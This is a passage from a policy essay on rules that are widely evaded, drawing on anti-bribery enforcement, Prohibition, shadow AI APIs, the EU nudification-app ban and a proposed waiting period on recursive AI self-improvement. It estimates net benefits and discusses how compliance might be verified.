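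If the two groups were equally careless before the rule, losing customers to violators can at worst cancel the rule's benefit, because nobody did the check before. The rule can do net harm only if violators do more harm per sale than the honest firms did before the rule. Suppose the two groups split a market of 1,000 sales evenly, each unchecked sale does 1 unit of harm if it comes from an honest firm and 1.5 if it comes from a violator, and the check removes all harm. Total harm is 1,250 before the rule. Afterwards, it is 1,050 if violators have 70% of the market and 1,350 if they have 90%. The rule does net harm once their share passes about 83%.

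The best evidence on this effect comes from bribery. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires its members to make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials, but it does not cover rivals from non-member countries. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. A country that prosecutes its own companies vigorously looks corrupt in such data, so they used only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country. They compared countries that had entered a stricter phase of enforcement, which began in 2010, with countries that had not.

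Six years after a country entered that phase, the gap between the two groups had widened by about one case a year, or 135% of the stricter countries' previous average. Companies can't cut their bribery by more than 100%, so some of the widening probably came from rivals who bribed more. Where the two groups hardly competed, companies under strict enforcement seemed to stop nearly all the bribery that this method can detect. Where competition was fiercest, the increase among their rivals was almost twice the reduction.

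Chapman, Jensen and colleagues had predicted this pattern with a formal model in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (2021). If ten equally placed firms compete for a contract worth $1 million, each can expect $100,000 on average. If five withdraw, each of the other five can expect $200,000, so a $150,000 bribe that was not worth paying before becomes worthwhile.

Rivals gained only because the rule worked on the firms it bound. The convention's previous, weaker phase of enforcement had no visible effect on bribery. The increase in rivals' bribery outweighed the reduction among bound firms only at extreme levels of competition, so the study doesn't show that the convention increased bribery overall. The case counts are small, and some of the allegations may be false.

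A rule can also give honest firms an advantage. In a separate study of investment by 3,871 companies between 2006 and 2011, Crippa found that companies bound by anti-bribery laws were 27% more likely than others to invest in moderately corrupt economies, but 52% less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones. This may be because a manager who risks prison at home has a good excuse to refuse a bribe, which helps where officials will accept a refusal, but a company that refuses loses the contract where every official expects payment.

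Buyers and insurers can reverse the selection effect too. In the example, honest firms lose nothing by doing the $8 check if buyers pay $5 more for a checked service, insurers charge $1 less and violators expect to lose $2 in penalties. A small penalty can therefore be enough if buyers and insurers cover most of the cost and buyers can tell who did the check. Chip buyers have a similar reason to stay legal, because Nvidia doesn't support smuggled chips.

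Disclosing AI use puts honest people at a disadvantage, at least for now. In 13 experiments that Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke ran with more than 5,000 people, participants consistently trusted people less if they admitted using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The university's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that being found out later reduces trust even more. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, staying silent preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below half. Better detection would therefore help honest users as well as expose people who hide their AI use.

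### What Prohibition did

From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned the production, sale and transport of alcohol, though not drinking it. Opponents of leaky rules often cite Prohibition as proof that such rules fail and enrich criminals, but both parts of that claim are disputed.

Economists have to infer how much people drank during Prohibition because there are no published sales figures for bootlegged alcohol. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* uses statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. It estimates that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, rose over the next several years to 60–70%, and stayed at virtually that level just after repeal. By these estimates, evasion grew over time, but Prohibition still kept drinking well below its earlier level.

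Later estimates vary widely. Miron's *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. But Dills and Miron's *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (2003) found that national Prohibition cut deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by about 10–20%. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites an older estimate that alcohol purchases were perhaps 20% lower in 1927–30 than in 1911–14, and argues that this drop was too small to justify the policy.

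The historian Jack Blocker thinks Prohibition worked better than its reputation suggests. His 2006 article, reprinted by Skeptic as *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, puts annual consumption at 2.6 US gallons of pure alcohol per person of drinking age before Prohibition and 1.2 gallons after repeal. Consumption did not pass its pre-Prohibition peak until the early 1970s. People had less money during the Great Depression, which must explain part of the low figure after repeal. But Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) note in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* that cigarette consumption, which faced no comparable ban, fell by only about 15% per person between 1929 and 1933.

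The black market did kill people. Bootleggers sold badly distilled spirits, and some of them redistilled industrial alcohol. In the mid-1920s the government ordered manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is almost impossible to remove, to industrial alcohol. Jacks and colleagues compared cities that legalized alcohol at different times in the 1930s and found that legalization was associated with an 11.6% fall in deaths from accidents other than car crashes, or 3,277 fewer deaths a year. They attribute the fall to fewer poisonings, though the category also includes other accidents.

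But in earlier work, Jacks and colleagues found that after repeal, infant deaths rose by 2.4 per 1,000 births in counties that allowed alcohol again, and by 2.8 in neighboring dry counties. They conclude that repeal probably made public health worse at the time. If so, Prohibition prevented more deaths than its poisoned alcohol caused, even though millions of people broke it.

Prohibition also seems to have increased violence less than gangster films suggest. *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?* (Owens, 2011) compared states that banned alcohol at different times and found that, on average, murder rates did not rise. In LSE's *Evidence from Prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (2014), Owens explains that fewer drunken killings offset any extra killings in the illegal trade. *Murder and the black market* (Livingston, 2016) found that state bans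 reduced murders in cities at first but had no measurable effect after three years. However, these averages can hide a change in who was killed. Jacks and colleagues describe Owens's finding that the ages of murder victims became more concentrated, which fits a violent illegal trade.

Prohibition was also an unusually broad ban. Legislators defined "intoxicating" drinks as those with 0.5% alcohol or more, which surprised brewers who had expected to keep selling moderate beer. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* argues that later partial bans have improved health at an acceptable cost without much enforcement. A black market has fewer customers when a rule lets people get most of what they want legally.

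### A black market in AI models

Some AI companies refuse to serve certain countries. Resellers have responded with "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass a customer's requests on to a well-known model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of them in use in 187 academic papers, many by researchers in places such as China. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down before the study ended.

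Customers could not tell what they were buying. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three of the services by comparing their answers with "fingerprints" of the real models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A buyer who gets a cheap substitute under a famous name is in much the same position as a drinker who gets redistilled industrial alcohol, though the substitute is far less dangerous. Scientists who never used the services may also be harmed if they rely on results that a paper credits to the wrong model.

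The fingerprint method is probabilistic, and the tests covered only three services. The resellers also attract customers with low prices, so some of this trade would exist without any regional restrictions. Counting all of its harm against the restrictions would overstate the harm they cause.

### Leaving safety to someone else

A rule for one company can make another less careful. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari show how in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The two companies in their model are the developer of a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for instance to give medical advice. The game goes as follows:

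1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the system to safety level *β*₀, at a cost of *c*₀*β*₀².
4. The specialist raises it to *β*₁, at a cost of *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)².

Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue is *rβ*₁. If the developer's share is *δ*, it earns *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀², and the specialist earns (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)². If either withdraws, both earn nothing.

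Suppose the companies split revenue equally and *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1. The formulas then give these results:

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
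| Specialist 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Specialist 1.00, developer 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer invests in safety because the specialist would otherwise stop at 0.25 and bring in little revenue. If a rule requires the specialist to reach at least 0.40 by itself, the developer no longer has that reason to invest and spends nothing, so the final product is less safe than with no rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Higher minimums improve safety, but the developer takes nearly all the profit. The last row is an example of the earlier result that a rule for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off.

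Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that there is always some minimum for the specialist that backfires if costs are quadratic and each company gets part of the revenue. They expect the same with other steeply rising costs. The result also requires that the developer moves first and can cut its own spending, and that the specialist can make up for missing safety work. A specialist often can't do that if the fault lies in how the developer trained the model. A developer that also sells directly to the public would have a further reason to keep its own system safe.

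"Weak" here means a low minimum that everyone obeys, because the model assumes strict penalties. Evasion changes the result. Suppose the minimum is 0.49 and a specialist that ignores it adds 0.25, the amount that pays best. If the developer spends nothing, it earns 0.245 when the specialist obeys and 0.125 when it doesn't. It does better by spending nothing only if it thinks the specialist is at least 52% likely to obey. At 80%, the developer stops investing and average safety falls to 0.44. At 50%, it keeps investing and the final level stays at 0.50. In this example, a little evasion makes the rule more harmful than if everyone obeyed it, but with a lot of evasion the rule doesn't reduce safety.

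No field study has tested this mechanism on AI companies. The mechanism is a good reason to bind developers as well as specialists, as the EU's AI Act does, but a much weaker reason to have no rule. The public can similarly become less careful, as when viewers trust pictures because they have no AI label.

### Stepping stone or substitute?

People who want strict AI rules disagree about whether to support weak ones in the meantime. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an essay by a supporter of an international ban on superintelligent AI, sets out both sides. Regulators would need to know who can build advanced AI before they could restrict it, so a monitoring rule is a step towards a ban. Mandatory safety reports and protection for whistleblowers could reveal a frightening incident and persuade governments to act. But campaigners have limited time, and legislators who have passed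 a weak law may think they have dealt with the problem.

The essay found the evidence inconclusive. The most rigorous study it cites, a 1983 review of experiments on whether people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a large one, had mixed results. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about legislatures. The essay favours weak rules but gives priority to strong ones, partly because there may be little time. Supporting a weak rule sometimes takes little effort, as when an organization endorses a modest bill that doesn't compete with a stronger one.

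The most encouraging precedent is the ban on foreign bribery, which the United States adopted alone in 1977. American companies complained that foreign rivals were taking their business with bribes, and according to Crippa and colleagues those complaints were critical to the American push for an international convention. The burden on honest firms thus led them to lobby for a wider rule. The convention followed in 1997, but the phase of enforcement that measurably reduced bribery began in 2010, 33 years after the American law, and AI rules may not have that long to take effect.

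It is also uncertain whether American prosecutions of foreign companies led those companies' home countries to start enforcing their own laws. In *Transnational Legal Spillover*, Acorn and Allen found that American enforcement no longer predicted home-country enforcement once they accounted for how much each country exports to corrupt places. Some of these countries might have started enforcing their laws anyway.

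American alcohol law went from weak state and local rules to a strong national one, then back to a mixture of state and local rules. The early bans often let people order alcohol by mail from elsewhere, until Congress in 1913 forbade shipments that broke a dry state's law. National Prohibition began in 1920. The Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby for it, expected the states to do most of the enforcement and did not insist on adequate federal funding, but many states did little.

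Blocker reports that after repeal some states kept their own bans, the last until 1966, and most of the others controlled sales through licensing. But Americans generally ignored alcohol problems from the 1930s through the 1960s, according to *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*. Blocker calls the belief that Prohibition failed perhaps its most powerful legacy. Aaron and Musto (1981), in *Alcohol and Public Policy*, quote a reviewer who used Prohibition's "dreadful example" to argue against drug controls. So a rule that looks like a failure can make later rules harder to pass, even if it achieved a good deal.

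The American chip controls fit neither pattern neatly. BIS has closed one gap after another since 2022, partly because companies' responses revealed them, but the government has since allowed sales to China of better chips than it permitted in mid-2025. Critics say the controls have done lasting harm by speeding up the development of China's own chip industry.

What happens after a weak rule passes probably depends on whether it produces information and creates a group that wants it strengthened. A duty to report AI incidents produces information. A rule that binds only some companies may create such a group, as it did for bribery. A law that requires companies to publish a safety plan, without saying what the plan must contain, does little of either, and a legislator could easily mistake it for protection.

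### Choosing whom to punish

When almost everyone breaks a rule, officials can punish almost anyone. They may choose the worst offenders, or they may choose people who are easy to catch or whom they dislike. The historian Lisa McGirr argues in *The War on Alcohol* (2016) that enforcement of Prohibition fell hardest on immigrants, African Americans and the poor, while better-off drinkers were mostly left alone. Legal scholars have a similar worry about prosecutors who use a minor charge to punish something else.

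AI rules create similar opportunities for selective punishment. Chinese regulators act against a tiny share of the unlabelled AI videos online, so they could pick out an uploader whose opinions they dislike and cite the labelling rule. No study has measured whether they do. An AI company has even more freedom, because it can close one account for a breach that thousands of others have committed and doesn't have to justify its choice in court. A regulator can reduce the danger by announcing its priorities in advance and choosing at random among similar cases. Researchers can check afterwards whether the people punished are typical of those who broke the rule.

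The claim that widely broken rules erode respect for law in general was common in the 1920s, but it has weaker support. *The Prohibition Issue* (1921), in a British journal, reported the charge that every class of Americans disregarded the law, but also noted that candidates who supported Prohibition kept winning elections. *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes massive and open violation. Neither measures how respect for other laws changed, so they can't show that drinkers also became more willing to cheat on their taxes or steal.

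Voters did not seem to mind the lawbreaking much. Opponents of Prohibition campaigned on the lawlessness it caused, but according to Blocker this argument won few votes in the 1920s. In 1928 Americans elected Herbert Hoover, who supported the ban, over an open opponent of it. The Depression changed their minds, when repeal promised jobs and tax revenue. Blocker suggests that evasion may even have helped Prohibition survive, because people who liked to drink could vote to deny alcohol to others and still get it themselves.

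## How can a proposed rule be judged before anyone has tried to evade it?

Historians have had a century to study Prohibition and still disagree about whether it worked. Legislators have to judge a rule before it has any record. They can still use the evidence about older rules if they go through the questions in order:

1. Describe the baseline, meaning what people would do without the rule.
2. Sort those people into rule-followers, opportunists and determined evaders. Decide whether harm grows with each breach, depends on one side's lead, or arrives when a single person succeeds.
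3. Estimate how many harmful acts the rule will stop in each group, and how many of those will happen some other way.
4. Add the expected effects on norms and on evidence.
5. Subtract the costs to people who obey, and any harm from people who behave worse because of the rule.
6. Write down which observation, by which date, would show that the rule has failed.

As a sum, the net benefit of a rule is

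Σ *nhs*(1 − *dq*) + *N* + *E* − *C* − *B*.

The Σ means working out the first part for each group and adding the results.

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| *n* | Harmful acts the group would commit without the rule |
| *h* | Harm done by each act |
| *s* | Share of those acts that the rule stops |
| *d* | Share of the stopped acts that people commit some other way |
| *q* | Harm of a displaced act, relative to the original |
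| *N* | Harm prevented because the rule changes what people think is right or usual |
| *E* | Harm prevented because the rule makes offenders easier to convict |
| *C* | Costs to people who obey and to the agency that enforces |
| *B* | Extra harm done by people who behave worse because of the rule |

Someone who obeys out of respect for the law is already counted in *s*, so *N* should include only other changes, such as a bystander who now objects. The first part applies when each act adds its own harm. If a single success would cause the whole disaster, the first part becomes the fall in the probability of disaster multiplied by the size of the disaster.

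Nobody will know most of these numbers in advance, but the calculation can still show which unknown the answer depends on most and how wrong a guess would have to be to change that answer.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU has banned nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nudes. Michael McNamara, one of the ban's negotiators, says in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the victims are overwhelmingly women. The ban is part of Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December.

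The text, as Jarovsky quotes it, forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. Violations can bring the Act's heaviest fines.

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban applies to tools built for nudification, to other systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it, and to deployers. A teenager who uses an app privately is probably not a deployer, so the ban would affect him mainly by making the app harder to get. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities enforce the AI Act together, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency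 requirements* (2026).

The wording of the EU ban on AI nudification apps leaves some room for avoidance. An app could make its pictures slightly cartoonish and argue that they aren't realistic. Companies could also dispute which safety measures count as "reasonable". *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

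The quoted text doesn't mention app stores, payment firms or search engines, although most of these apps depend on at least one of them to find customers or collect money. The Commission may be able to reach the largest app stores and search engines through the Digital Services Act.

Earlier attempts to suppress such tools had mixed results. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification websites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. About a year later, ten of the 16 were offline or blocked in California. But in mid-2025 Indicator, the publication that audited AI labels, counted 85 such sites with about 18.5 million visitors a month. Visits and visitors aren't comparable, so these figures don't show whether the trade shrank, but customers still had plenty of sites to choose from.

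Indicator also found that 62 of the 85 sites relied on Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivery, so two companies could have disrupted most of them. In May 2025 Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed after one service provider cut it off. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found dozens of nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Apple then removed 28, and Google suspended others. Both stores already had rules against such apps, so Apple and Google had either missed them or not looked hard for them.

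General-purpose services may matter more than any of these sites. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around the start of 2026. Its developer, xAI, restricted the feature after an international outcry.

### Filling in the sum for the ban

Each fake harms its victim, so harm grows roughly with the number of fakes. Suppose that without the ban, people in the EU would make 1,000 fakes in some period.

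| Tool people would use without the ban | Fakes | Share the ban stops | Fakes stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large general-purpose services | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Apps and websites that depend on stores, search and card payments | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Hidden foreign sites and downloadable models | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 620 |

All these numbers are guesses. If 30% of the 620 stopped fakes get made with another tool, the ban prevents 434, and if 80% do, it prevents 124. The ban would increase the number of fakes only if *dq* were above 1. With 30% displacement, those who switched would have to make more than 3.3 times as many fakes as before. That is unlikely, but it could happen because a downloadable model has no daily limit and no price per picture.

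The baseline is just as uncertain. After the outcry over Grok, the large services might have blocked these images without any law. In that case the first row would not count as an effect of the ban, and with 30% displacement the ban would prevent 182 fakes instead of 434.

The remaining terms look small or favourable. Few people have a legitimate use for a tool that undresses identifiable strangers, so the main drawback is that services will wrongly refuse some medical, artistic or swimwear images. They will probably also refuse users whose subjects consented, since providers can't easily check. The ban also makes evidence easier to get. Prosecutors can prove an app's purpose from its advertising without finding a victim, and a large service that leaves out safeguards after a journalist has reported the problem will struggle to claim it did not know.

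So the ban probably does good under almost any plausible guess, but how much is very uncertain. Putting duties on a few intermediaries could increase the benefit. If stores, card companies and search engines together raised the second row from 60% to 90% and cut displacement to 15%, the ban would prevent 629 fakes. Card companies could also report merchants with suspicious sales, as Danish employers report salaries, although some sites would switch to cryptocurrency.

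Surveys that ask teenagers whether someone has made a fake nude of them would be a better test of the ban than the number of apps removed, which would be a poor one. A survey taken soon could ask about 2026 and serve as the baseline. If by the end of 2028 the rate in the EU had not fallen relative to similar countries without a ban, the ban in its current form would have failed. The AI Act already requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing, and the Commission could review the ban then.

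### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

The second rule is only a proposal. Companies increasingly use AI models to develop better ones, which is called recursive self-improvement. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that this could happen faster than people can learn to understand and control the systems. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. One principle is a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one.

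Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If research runs *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *W* days delays progress by *W*(1 − 1/*r*) days.

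| Research speed with the new model, relative to the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That figure compares AI help with no AI help, so the gain from a single new model is probably smaller.

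Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of models might reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 12 weeks. Even six waits of 60 to 90 days would add only six to nine months if each model doubled the speed of research. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. The wait would therefore have to work alongside the other principles, which include the power to block training.

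The delay is also roughly what a company gains by secretly skipping the wait. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that cheated on two or three models in a row could gain a lead of about that size. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most. If a 90-day wait delays each model by 45 days and Chinese companies don't wait, a six-month lead would last about four generations of models.

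### Detecting a breach in time

The usual way of judging enforcement doesn't work here, because one violator could matter more than all the companies that obey. Arms negotiators faced the same difficulty with the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. The American negotiator Paul Nitze told senators that verification would be "effective" if the United States could detect any militarily significant breach in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Under this standard, small breaches are tolerable, and the speed of detection matters as much as its likelihood.

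Suppose a breach becomes dangerous after six months and governments need two months to respond. Inspectors then have four months to find it. If they have a 5% chance of finding it each month, they have a 46% chance of finding it within a year but only a 19% chance within four months. They would need a monthly chance of about 44% to catch 90% of breaches in time. Convicting a chip smuggler three years later still deters others, but finding this breach three years later would be too late to prevent the danger.

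Inspectors also need something to measure. Under the INF Treaty, they used a detector to distinguish missile types by their neutron emissions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). No comparable instrument can show that an AI system is dangerous before it does harm.

A company that broke Amodei's waiting rule would probably do so in its own offices, on computers everyone knows about, so satellites would not help detect it. In his September essay, Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, the key step in making such commitments verifiable. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at every power plant since 1978.

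Evaluators could still miss ways that companies avoid a rule. A company could release several small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly more capable". It could also distil the new model into a smaller one and use that immediately. Anthropic's 14-day rule lets the new model do safety and security research, and some of that research might also make future models more capable.

### Finding hidden projects

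Projects outside the monitored companies are harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become impossible.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller ones start to look like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, though it had concentrated on large sites. It had traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Nobody knows who owns somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary companies, but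 they would be enough for many hidden projects.

The blind spot also grows as chips improve. They deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At that rate, in three years a 10-megawatt building could hold enough of the newest chips to match about 40,000 H100s. Monitoring the power grid may not catch larger sites either, since a state could power one with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites.

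Research is even easier to hide than training. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a hidden project would eventually need more chips. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on such research, including whistleblower rewards, sting operations and testing new models for unexplained gains in ability. International inspectors could demand short-notice visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these, but no country has ever used that provision.

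Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a hidden programme working at 10% of the earlier level would take ten years to make the progress the field used to make in one. But AI systems may soon do most AI research, and a small team with many copies of a good model would not need the scientists who had left the field.

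### How much leakage can a slowdown survive?

The first step in judging a rule like this is to estimate how much it changes the risk of disaster. Let the risk be *a* without the rule, *b* if the rule holds, and *c* if a violator secretly gets ahead. The rule reduces the risk if the chance of such a violator is below (*a* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*). The figures below are invented, with *a* at 10%.

| Rule | Risk if it holds (*b*) | Risk if a hidden violator gets ahead (*c*) | Highest tolerable chance of that |
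| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short wait | 8% | 11% | 67% |
| Full halt | 2% | 25% | 35% |
| Full halt, with a more dangerous violator | 2% | 50% | 17% |

A short wait achieves less than a halt, but a hidden violator is less dangerous during a wait because other companies stay close behind it. With the figures in the first two rows, a halt leaves less risk than a wait only if the chance of a hidden violator is below 30%. The better governments get at finding hidden projects, the stricter a rule they can justify.

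People who disagree about slowing down AI often disagree about *c*, and no experiment will settle it. Estimates of the harm from delay are also guesses. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so in his view each month of delay harms patients. A waiting rule also has some value as evidence in court. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and Mowshowitz (2026) supports this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that had broken the rule would struggle to claim that it had been careful, though a lawsuit is little use after a catastrophe.

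The waiting rule alone is probably worth trying among the American companies, because they are few and a wait can turn a race into an assurance problem, in which each company obeys if it trusts the others to. Predicting whether the rule would work abroad takes much more guesswork. Before passing it, Congress could name two signs of failure and require a review if either appears. One is that evaluators find a breach more than four months old. The other is that developers who aren't bound by the rule halve their distance from the leaders within a year. The review might lengthen, shorten or end the wait.

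The most useful design change would be to register chips earlier in the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three make the special memory they need. If these few firms reported every new chip to a register, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the register began. If the total capacity of the chips sold each year keeps growing about 2.5-fold annually, a complete register of new chips would cover about 60% of the world's AI capacity after one year and 84% after two, even if inspectors never found any older chips.
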